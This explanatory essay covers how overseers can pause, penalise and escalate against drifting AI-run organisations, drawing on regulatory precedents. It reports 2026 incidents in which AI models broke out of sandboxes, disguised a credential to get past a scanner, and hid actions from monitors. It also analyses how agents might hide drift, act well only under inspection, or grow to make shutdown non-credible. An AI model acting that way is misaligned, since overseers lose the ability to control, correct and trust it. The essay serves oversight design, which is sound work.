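An overseer first has to decide which activities to stop. A full pause of the freight company would strand goods in warehouses and leave drivers unpaid. A partial pause forbids particular acts, such as signing new contracts or spending more than a set sum each week. It works best when those acts relate to what the overseer suspects. The owners worry that the firm is hoarding money, so they have reason to forbid long leases and cap spending, but no reason to stop deliveries.

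Somebody also has to run the essential services during a pause. If the pause is partial, the agents can continue to run them, provided the owners trust them that far. A full pause requires a caretaker, perhaps a retired transport manager or a rival haulier, with authority to finish deliveries and pay carriers. If no one can take over, a full pause is not much milder than dissolution. Unlike an ordinary firm, an AI-run firm may have no staff who know which customer needs a call before a delivery, so the caretaker needs passwords, a customer list and some practice. The owners could provide that practice by handing over the firm for one quiet weekend a year.

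The owners should ask the bank to enforce any limit on spending, because a limit that exists only in the agents' instructions depends on the agents obeying it. The bank could require an owner's approval for each payment above a certain size, or for any payment to a new recipient. Freezing the whole account would be a mistake, since the firm would default on its debts and an auditor could no longer tell how healthy the firm had been. The caretaker and the auditor will both need the firm's records, so an outsider should hold a copy that they can read.

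A full pause gives an auditor time to trace last quarter's cash, but it also stops new evidence about how the firm's agents behave. While the firm makes no payments, the overseer can't see how its agents would handle them. To find out, the overseer has to let them do some work under observation.

Finally, the overseer has to decide what happens when the pause reaches its time limit. If the firm resumes automatically, a drifted firm can avoid correction by stalling until the pause ends. If the firm stays paused until the overseer approves a restart, a slow or understaffed overseer can ruin a sound firm without finding anything wrong.

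### Clinical holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both of these defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application and may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. If the FDA objects, or becomes worried about a trial already under way, it can impose a clinical hold. The company must answer the FDA's concerns, and the FDA has 30 days to respond once it receives a complete answer. The trial cannot proceed until the FDA gives permission.

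The 30-day limit applies only to the FDA. A company that has to run a new animal study before it can answer may need many months, and the hold continues throughout. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year or more, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

A full hold stops all clinical work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as the higher doses. Under a full hold, patients already taking the drug normally have to stop, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them.

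The experimental drug TKM-Ebola shows why a partial hold can be useful. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* recounts that the FDA put the drug's trial on hold in early July 2014, after healthy volunteers developed raised levels of cytokines (immune signalling proteins). In August, with an epidemic spreading in West Africa, the FDA eased this to a partial hold, which allowed infected patients to receive the drug. The side effect was possibly worth risking for someone likely to die of Ebola, though not for a healthy volunteer. Before an inquiry is complete, an overseer can likewise lift a pause for the activities whose interruption does the most harm.

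The FDA commonly puts proposed tests of plant-based medicines on hold. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that the agency had received 739 applications for such tests by the end of 2020, and that about a quarter ended in a hold or a withdrawal at the first review, often because the applicant had supplied too little information. Plant extracts are harder to standardise than ordinary drugs, so the share for ordinary drugs may well be lower.

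Outsiders can't easily count how many holds the FDA eventually lifts, because applications for unapproved drugs are confidential and companies choose what to announce. Data from China are a rough substitute. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* followed 294 suspended trials.

| Outcome | All suspended trials | Suspended for safety reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 26 (9%) | 1 (5%) |
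| Ended early | 80 (27%) | 4 (19%) |
| Still suspended | 188 (64%) | 16 (76%) |
| Total | 294 | 21 |

Of the 106 trials whose suspension had ended, about one in four had restarted. Of the 147 suspended for more than a year, only three had. Many trials had stopped for lack of benefit, supply problems or shortage of money, so these figures do not show that suspension itself ended them. But they do suggest that an overseer's willingness to lift a pause may not be enough to reverse it. While a trial is suspended, its staff take other jobs and its backers may lose interest. An AI-run firm could lose its customers and lenders in the same way.

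### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women, out of more than 6.8 million people vaccinated, had developed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets. The agencies wanted to look for further cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

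The pause had no fixed end date. The CDC's advisers met on 14 April and asked for more data. By their next meeting, on 23 April, the number of confirmed clotting cases had risen to 15 among roughly 8 million doses. The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccinations. The agencies lifted the pause that day and added a warning about clots. Within ten days, they had learned more about the risk and told doctors how to treat the clots.

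The pause did little direct harm to the country as a whole, because this vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses given and the Pfizer and Moderna programmes continued. It did more harm to the people who most needed a single-dose vaccine, such as homeless people whom a clinic might not find again for a second injection.

The pause's lasting effect on public trust is much harder to measure. American vaccinations peaked at over 3 million a day in mid-April and then fell for weeks. They would probably have fallen even without the pause, because about half of American adults had already received at least one dose by the peak, and the most willing had mostly gone first.

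Several European countries suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 over similar clots, while others kept using it. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared the two groups using 15 weeks of data to separate the effect of a pause from trends common to both. But people in the countries that did not pause could read the same alarming news, and if it made them less willing to be vaccinated too, the comparison would understate the harm from pausing.

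The American pause applied nationwide, so no group of states could be used for comparison. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, instead estimated changes in hesitancy from a web survey that asked people about a situation that did not happen. Answers to such questions are a weak guide to behaviour. The survey also showed that the public did not fully understand what the CDC had said about the pause, which should worry an overseer whatever the effect on uptake.

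A pause is rarer and more visible than a letter of questions, so customers may think the overseer has found wrongdoing. An overseer who pauses the freight company's new contracts should tell existing customers which services will continue, when the next decision is due, and that nobody has yet found any wrongdoing.

### Rushing to act before a halt

Stock exchanges use trading halts, known as circuit breakers, to stop panics. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Investors know in advance how long a halt will last, whereas a clinical hold is open-ended. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard regulatory tool against such panics, but as poorly understood.

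One difficulty is that traders can see a halt coming. Suppose an investor has borrowed money to buy shares and the market is down 6%. At 7% trading will stop, and the investor will be unable to sell whatever news arrives. Selling now avoids that risk, but it pushes the market closer to the 7% limit and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with such a halt. In the model, as the price approaches the trigger, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely relative to large gains. This "magnet effect" makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a circuit breaker for falling prices tends to lower the share price.

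China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016 looks like an extreme case. A 5% fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, MIT Sloan reports, and the authorities quickly abolished it. On both days the market reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. On 7 January trading ended about half an hour after it began.

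Critics blamed the low first limit and the narrow gap between the two limits, which left traders very little time to sell after the first halt. Other factors probably contributed. China's currency was weakening, and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so prices might have fallen steeply even without the breaker. Four trading days are too few to separate these causes, and the case for the magnet effect rests more on the model and its tests than on what happened in China.

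Agents that know a spending cap takes effect when the cash balance falls to a certain level could sign several leases just before it does. Honest outsiders might rush too. A carrier that hears the owners may soon restrict payments will want its money in advance, which drains the account and makes the firm look worse. A market panic needs many traders who each fear the others, so the analogy with markets fits the carriers better than the agents, since a network of agents may act as one decision-maker.

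Changing the trigger can reduce the rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* derives the magnet effect mathematically and finds that it is weaker when a halt is triggered by volatility instead of a price level. The owners could cap spending whenever it rises unusually fast, whatever the balance. They could also make every large contract take effect a week after signing, unless an owner approves it sooner, so that the agents gain nothing by signing one just before a pause. China's two limits also suggest leaving a wide gap between the triggers for a partial and a full pause, so that the overseer has time to see whether the partial pause is working.

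### The AI developers' pauses of 2026

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work several times in 2026. They stopped models and training runs rather than organisations, and each company was judging its own work. But unlike the cases from medicine and finance, these pauses involved AI agents.

OpenAI suspended internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods after it repeatedly got round its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two examples. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential,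 so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

During the pause, OpenAI wrote new tests based on these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When it then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

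OpenAI's replay is a good template for a release test because it repeats the conduct that caused the pause. It was also lenient. It covered few situations, and chance affected whether the model would misbehave again in each. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. An overseer should define severity before seeing the results.

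In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and there was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that failed stricter security requirements. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in specifically (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

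A good deal of work continued during OpenAI's two-week pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately, with safety research among the first. Smaller training runs went on while the largest planned one stayed on hold. The pause ended after OpenAI had strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, but its account gives no measurable standard for either. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, dates the end of the hold on the largest run to 28 August.

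OpenAI also introduced a standing rule for very short pauses. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, three teams receive an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule therefore does not allow the activity to continue just because the teams are unsure or nobody has acted. Even a brief pause depends on constant, expensive monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

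The September pause was wider, covering both training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, which led to patches and tighter network restrictions. OpenAI concluded that agents no longer had an easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

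The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

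Anthropic's summer pause came after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also paused the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. This training resumed in stages, most of it after Anthropic had installed a classifier, a program that detects attempts to escape. At the end of August, some environments still awaited a manual review and others a better classifier.

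An earlier freeze at Anthropic had clearer release criteria. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after fixing its fault. Each repaired environment also needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

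On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave better security and alignment as the reason, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). This latest pause did not follow an incident. Smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. In his essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

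The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough. The post accepts that there was some delay, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it would be "more than a month" and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for an AI-run organisation that offers to pause itself, because its owners may have no comparable document to check.

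Although these pauses were short, OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research, and Amodei writes of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing a freight company could be worse. A developer can restart training from a saved copy of the model and keep selling its existing products in the meantime, but a freight company has no similar way to restore its customers' goodwill.

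### Keeping a pause cheap

A narrow pause helps most when the overseer can enforce it from outside the firm. For the freight company, that could mean a bank limit on payments to new recipients and a ban on leases longer than three months, while deliveries and ordinary bills continue. The owners would need to check with landlords and equipment suppliers that the firm is following the ban, because a lease can bind the firm before any money leaves its account.

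A fixed end date limits the losses from a pause but could release a firm that has drifted. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that pacing AI development means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. She has a point, but a standard without a date can keep a sound firm closed indefinitely, as some of China's suspended trials suggest. The owners can treat the date as a deadline for a decision instead of an automatic restart. After four weeks they would have to lift the restrictions, extend them once for a stated reason, or move to a stronger step. If they failed to decide, the partial restrictions would lapse but the closer inspection would continue.

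The release criteria should be few and checkable. The freight company might have to use bank and customer records to account for all the retained cash, show that no agent can change its own payment limit, and process a month of invoices under supervision without an unexplained payment. An auditor outside the firm's control should judge the results. If the firm meets the criteria in the second week, the restrictions should end then, because keeping them for the full four weeks would only add to the cost.

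Regulators could also compensate firms that turn out to be sound. In the thousand-firm example, paying 10 to each firm that the inquiry clears would cost about 48, of which less than 4 would go to drifted firms cleared by mistake. The example already counts the loss from every pause, so the payments would shift cleared firms' losses from their owners to the regulator without raising the policy's total cost. Owners would then have less reason to fight a pause in court, but a regulator short of money might hesitate to order one. A levy of about 0.05 on each of the thousand firms would prevent this by covering the payments. The regulator should pay only for losses the firm can document, so that no firm can profit from provoking a pause.

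## How graded penalties change the conduct of the organisation being watched

Knowing about the ladder might deter some firms from drifting, an effect the thousand-firm example left out, or it might lead them to hide it. Economists have studied how graded penalties affect conduct since the early 1980s, mostly among taxpayers and polluting factories. They call enforcement state-dependent when an organisation's treatment depends on its past record as well as its latest offence. Their results apply to AI-run organisations only by analogy.

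### Two groups of firms

In the simplest model of enforcement, a firm obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. This model predicts that many firms will break environmental rules, because inspections are rare and fines are small. Friesen (2001) points out in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* that most firms comply anyway.

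One explanation is that firms care how the regulator will treat them later. In 1982 Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson described a tax system that audits people more often after catching them in an offence. Winston Harrington applied a similar idea to pollution in 1988. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and gives them small fines. A firm that fails an inspection moves to a second group, which faces frequent inspections and large fines, and it can return only by passing an inspection there.

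Suppose obeying the rule costs a firm 200 per period. In the first group, the regulator inspects 20% of firms each period and fines violators 50, so the expected fine is 10. In the second group, it inspects 50% and fines violators 300, so the expected fine is 150. A firm that looks only one period ahead does better by breaking the rule in either group.

Now suppose that 90% of the firms that pass an inspection in the second group return to the first. A firm that obeys in the second group then has a 45% chance of leaving it each period. If the firm discounts costs by 10% per period and obeys only in the second group, its total future costs are 876.6 when it starts in that group and 599.3 when it starts in the first, so moving to the first group saves it about 277. Obeying costs 50 more than the expected fine, but the chance of moving is worth about 112 after discounting, so the firm obeys.

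A firm's chance of returning to the first group matters as much as the punishment. If only 10% of the firms that pass an inspection return, the chance of leaving the second group falls to 5% per period, and a firm there does better to break the rule forever. Similarly, an enhanced audit that continues however well a firm behaves would give the firm little reason to improve.

In this example, the firm still breaks the rule whenever it is in the first group, because the small fine and the risk of being moved together cost it about 60, while obeying would cost 200. Overall, it obeys in about 31% of periods. Friesen shows that dividing firms into groups has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that obeys in both groups pays the same in each, so the prospect of moving to the second group does not deter it, and only the first group's fine can keep it obedient. Harrington's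 scheme saves money for a regulator who will tolerate some violations.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested these incentives on 114 American students, using the numbers above in one of seven versions. In that version, students who always chose the more profitable option would never have complied in the first group and would always have complied in the second. The actual compliance rates were 11% and 63%. Across the versions, students broke the rule more often when compliance was expensive or escape was unlikely, as Harrington's model predicts, but their behaviour changed less sharply than in the model. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always.

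A harsher variant adds a third group for habitual offenders, with no way out. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1984 that this can greatly reduce violations, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they do, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, as Cason and Gangadharan note. With the 5% error rate from the thousand-firm example, a sound firm audited every quarter would fail an audit about every five years. A system of graduated responses to drift therefore needs to let old failures expire.

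### Offences that may be accidents

When a tax authority finds unreported income, it cannot tell whether the taxpayer cheated or forgot. Rubinstein (1979) starts from this problem in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*. Society may want to be lenient towards mistakes, but leniency encourages people to commit the offence deliberately.

Rubinstein's solution is to judge the whole record when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. The authority works out how often an honest person would offend by accident, adds a margin for bad luck, and punishes only those who exceed the total. As the record grows, the margin shrinks as a share of it, because luck evens out. If a sound firm misses its payout target by accident in one quarter out of ten, an overseer might tolerate three misses in the first ten quarters (30%) but only 16 in the first hundred (16%). A sound firm would exceed either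 limit only once or twice in a hundred cases.

Penalising a firm only when it misses targets more often than accidents would explain protects unlucky firms, but a new firm can deliberately break its instructions for several quarters before its record looks suspicious. This rule is therefore better suited to deciding when to impose penalties than when to ask questions or order audits, which the overseer can do after a single miss. The overseer also has to estimate the accident rate, and if the estimate is too high, firms can drift from their instructions without being penalised.

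### Persuasion backed by force

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a broader scheme in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which depicts enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator uses persuasion, and most cases should end there. The next levels are warning letters, civil fines and criminal penalties. At the top, the regulator suspends or revokes a firm's licence. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it reforms.

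Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion, partly because it is cheap. They also believe that many managers want to obey the law, and that punishing them at once would turn goodwill into resistance. But a manager who cares only about profit has no reason to listen unless the regulator can also punish. Their pyramid of escalating penalties therefore depends on firms believing that the regulator would use the most severe ones.

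In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom describes graduated sanctions in communities that had successfully shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. A first offender often paid very little, and penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. Ostrom argues that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe their neighbours do too. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that somebody is watching.

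Unlike Ostrom's farmers, an AI-run firm may not have to live beside the people it cheats. It is also uncertain whether its agents have anything like a manager's wish to obey the law. Persuasion could still work on them more simply, by supplying a fact or instruction they lacked.

### Three statuses under the Clean Air Act

The most detailed evidence on escalation comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), which studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts enforce the Clean Air Act. Regulators classify each plant as in compliance, a regular violator, or a high-priority violator if its violations are serious or repeated. Inspections and fines increase with each status. A high-priority violator also gets deadlines for repairs and keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

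In 2011, a closed valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals at a Texas oil refinery, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. The next year it had a small release like several before 2011, but the regulator doubled the fine because of the refinery's high-priority status. After the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, it returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

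The data cover 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to September 2013, or 2,355,908 plant-quarters (one plant observed for one quarter). Plants were compliant in 95.6% of these, and only 4.2% of plants were ever high-priority violators. Regular violators invested in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters, and high-priority violators in 17.5%. High-priority violators have more to repair, so this difference alone does not show that harsher treatment causes investment.

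To separate the two, Blundell and colleagues modelled how a plant responds to enforcement. Each quarter the regulator may inspect the plant, fine it or change its status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest, weighing the cost against the fines and other burdens it can expect with and without the investment. The researchers could not observe how large these burdens were to a plant, so they looked for the values that best reproduced plants' actual choices. For the most common type, about 44% of plants, investing was equivalent to a $450,000 fine and an inspection to a $37,400 fine. For a second type, about 17%, investing was equivalent to a $218,300 fine, and high-priority status was much more burdensome than for the first type.

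They then simulated the same plants under different fines.

| Average result per quarter | Existing fines | Equal fines, same total | Equal fines, same pollution damage | Double fines for high-priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with high-priority status | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Plants inspected | 9.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Fines per plant | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
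| Pollution damage per plant | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

If the regulator fined all violators equally and collected the same total, pollution damage would rise by 164%. It would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep damage at its existing level without escalation. Many plants would remain high-priority violators under equal fines because that status would no longer bring higher fines. Making the existing escalation steeper by doubling fines for high-priority violators would raise total fines by 13% and reduce damage by only 3.3%.

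Escalation helps here because fines are hard for the regulator to impose. The law caps them, firms can go bankrupt, and politicians object if the EPA closes plants over small offences. Without these constraints, the regulator would do better to charge each violator for the full damage it causes. In the simulation, that policy reduces damage by another 13.7%, but fines are 173 times as high.

### Why the scheme spares a plant that tried

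The online appendix to the study explains the advantage of escalation with a two-period example. A plant has one violation in the first period and may have another in the second. It can pay for a repair between the periods, but the repair sometimes fails. The regulator sees every violation and wants to get the plant to attempt the repair with as few fines as possible.

Suppose the repair costs 10 and works 80% of the time, and the chance of a new violation is 50%. The regulator has three ways to make the repair worthwhile.

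- It can charge 12.5 for each outstanding violation in each period. The repair then saves the plant an average of 10 in fines, just enough to cover its cost. But the plant pays 12.5 in the first period, before it has had any chance to repair anything, and expects to pay another 8.75 in the second.
- It can charge nothing for one violation and 25 for two at once. A plant that skips the repair has a 50% chance of paying, and one that attempts it has a 10% chance, so the repair again saves 10. The expected fine for a plant that attempts the repair falls to 2.5.
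- It can use the plant's history and charge 10 only if the plant had a violation and did not attempt the repair. The plant attempts it and pays nothing, even if the repair fails.

The last policy is the cheapest because it penalises organisations that neglect repairs but not those whose repairs fail through bad luck. It also fits the Clean Air Act data. One quarter after investing, 49% of high-priority violators had returned to compliance, 26% had become regular violators, and 25% still had high-priority status. A regulator that fined failed repairs as heavily as no repair would punish many plants that had done what it wanted.

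But the regulator has to be able to see that the plant really tried. A factory that installs new filters has spent money and can show the equipment, while an AI-run firm can rewrite an agent's instructions and produce a long report on the improvement at almost no cost. The owners of the freight company should therefore give credit only for repairs they can test, for example by checking whether the payments agent can now send the bank a small transfer.

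### How firm the evidence is

The true increases could be much smaller or larger than the estimates of 164% and 519%, because the simulated damage of $4.04 million has a standard error of $1.19 million. Blundell and colleagues also left the inspection rate for each status unchanged, because changing it might have altered what the regulator discovers in ways they could not predict. Their result therefore covers escalating fines and the burden of high-priority status, but not the effect of escalating inspections, which would be a large part of any graduated response to drift.

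Blundell and colleagues also had to infer most investments from official records that a violation had ended. Following earlier research, they treated plants' self-reports as accurate, because the expected penalty for deliberately deceiving the regulator is far higher than the penalty for polluting. That assumption is much less safe for an AI-run organisation, whose agents may not fear prosecution.

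Other studies support parts of the result. The EPA kept a watch list of high-priority violators slow to resolve their violations, and some of the names became public from late 2011. Mary Evans estimates in *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) that a plant's average probability of violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after its first listing. Another study, by Blundell alone, used plants in nearby southern states for comparison and found that ordinary enforcement works and that the prospect of later treatment may matter.

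Field tests of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid have been less clear. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker reported mixed results in 2009 for Australian businesses that had dealt with the competition regulator. Such tests are hard to interpret because regulators usually treat the worst firms most harshly, which can make harsh treatment look harmful even when it helps.

Shimshack and Ward (2018) challenge the practice of reserving severe penalties for repeat offenders. They found that under the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom offend. The difference arose because a regulator rarely has to carry out a threat against a firm that rarely offends, not because these firms were more sensitive to punishment. Suppose a credible threat prevents two violations a year in each of two groups. If one group still commits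 40 and the other commits four, the regulator has to impose 40 sanctions in the first group but only four in the second to prevent the same number of violations.

This finding is compatible with the Clean Air Act result, since Shimshack and Ward studied the effect of one more sanction, while Blundell and colleagues studied the effect of removing escalation entirely. But it is a reason not to make the early penalties too lenient. A firm with a clean record should know that deliberately misleading the overseer will bring a serious response the first time.

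### Good behaviour during inspections

In Harrington's model, some firms obey the rule only while they are under close inspection. They do so to return to lighter inspection, then break the rule again. A clean report at the end of an enhanced audit is therefore weak evidence of how a firm will behave a year later.

Auditors can reduce this problem by examining past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe a laboratory study by James Alm and colleagues (1993) in which being caught led to audits of either later or earlier periods. Audits of later periods produced less compliance, because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the next two periods. That strategy did not work when the audits covered earlier periods. Pollution regulators usually cannot audit the past, because they cannot measure last year's smoke. But the owners of the freight company can read last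 year's payments and messages if they have kept a copy outside the agents' control. They could announce that any failed audit will lead to a review of the previous two years.

However, the records have to exist. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* reports evidence of strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors. A gap in an AI-run firm's logs should therefore count as a warning sign, particularly if it coincides with an unusual payment.

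### A top rung that firms believe in

In the two-group example, the firm obeys in the second group because it expects to pay the large fine if it fails an inspection. This incentive weakens if the firm thinks the regulator will often relent. When the chance of having to pay falls below about 58%, the firm does better to break the rule in both groups, and the regulator's continued inspections and letters no longer affect what it does.

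A threat to dissolve an AI-run firm is believable only if the overseer would be better off carrying it out. In the thousand-firm example, that holds once the probability of drift passes 25%. If the freight company becomes the only haulier its customers can use, the loss from closing it might be 390 instead of 100, almost as much as the loss from drift. The threshold then rises to 97.5%, and the overseer will hardly ever be sure enough to dissolve it. A firm can therefore weaken the threat by growing, or by signing contracts that only it can fulfil.

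One remedy is to make the most severe penalty less damaging to the owners. They could dismiss the agents and keep the company, handing its contracts to a human manager or to agents built on a different model. This threat is more believable if a caretaker has already practised running the firm. A rule that requires action at a set threshold, like those for failing banks, can also help an overseer who would otherwise back down.

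The harshest penalty can also come too soon. If a small offence and a large one bring the same punishment, a firm that has committed the small one faces no further punishment for committing the large one. Economists call the extra penalty for the worse offence marginal deterrence. If the freight company's agents expected dissolution for holding back a fifth of the payout, they would have no reason to stop at a fifth.

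### What an AI-run firm stands to lose

The Clean Air Act model is based on the assumptions that plant operators want to avoid fines and can fix what is wrong. An overseer needs to check that both hold for an AI-run organisation before applying the model's results to it.

The owners of the freight company, whom the drift has harmed, would pay any fine imposed on it. The fine would influence the agents only if they considered the firm's profit when making decisions, as agents instructed to maximise profit might. Agents that had come to favour the firm's growth might respond more to a limit on spending or new contracts, because this would directly restrict growth. An overseer should choose penalties that affect the agents' decisions and test whether they do, perhaps by imposing a small restriction and watching how the agents respond.

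The agents also have to know about the penalty when they make their next decision. Luna, which lost track of its own attendance policy, could presumably lose track of a warning too. The owners could put the firm's current status and the conditions for improving it into the standing instructions that every agent receives. If they replace the underlying model, the firm's record becomes a weaker guide to its future conduct, because the new agents did not make the earlier decisions. Inspecting the firm closely for the first few months would make more sense than forgiving it or penalising it for its whole history.

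Fear of penalties can also distort a sound firm's conduct. If low payouts lead to audits, the freight company's agents might pay out too much and let the three-month reserve shrink. The owners would receive more money at first but have a weaker company later. An overseer can reduce this risk by checking the reserve as well as the payouts.

### Drift by error and drift by purpose

An organisation may drift because its agents have lost or misunderstood an instruction. For example, the freight company's payments agent might calculate the reserve from fuel prices that are two years out of date. It can correct the calculation once it is told about the mistake, and a penalty adds little. The evidence from polluting plants is of limited use here because it mostly concerns firms that know what to do and weigh the cost of doing it.

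Drift by purpose occurs when the agents consistently pursue something the owners did not ask for, such as a larger firm, and adapt their actions to achieve it. This does not require a conscious plan. The agents then learn from a warning which behaviour attracts attention. They might resume the payouts and borrow to replace the money paid out. OpenAI's long-running model got round its credential scanner in much the same way.

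Escalation can help separate firms that drift by error from those that drift on purpose, if the two groups respond differently to the first warning. Blundell and colleagues describe a similar sorting of polluters, in which plants that can invest cheaply do so while they are regular violators, and those with high costs wait until they become high-priority violators. Suppose that six of the eight drifted firms flagged in the thousand-firm example drifted by error and two on purpose, and that a warning cures five of the six. If the two purposeful firms ignore the warning, they are two of the three drifted firms that remain visible, and the overseer can concentrate on those three.

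But if the two learn to hide their drift, seven of the eight firms will look normal, though two of those seven are still drifting. The eighth, which still shows a problem, has drifted by mistake. An overseer who escalates penalties using only the original indicator would then punish the firm that drifted by mistake and release the two that are hiding their drift.

An overseer should check a correction using a measure that the warning did not mention. If the owners of a freight company run by AI agents sent it a warning about payouts, they could look at its debts, leases and new bank accounts. They could also compare weeks when the agents expect an inspection with weeks when they don't, since an honest mistake, such as an outdated fuel price, would cause the same error in both. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence. Random mistakes sometimes favour the owners, whereas purposeful drift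 should usually favour the same goal, but a single wrong figure can also push every payout the same way.

Penalising disclosed mistakes less than concealed ones also encourages honesty. The EPA offers large reductions in penalties to plants that find and disclose their own violations, if they meet certain conditions. The owners of the freight company could promise that if an agent reports a mistake before anyone asks, it will have to be repaired but will not lead to new restrictions. That promise should not cover the same mistake indefinitely, or the agents could report it every quarter and never fix it.

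## How frequent false alarms affect the overseers

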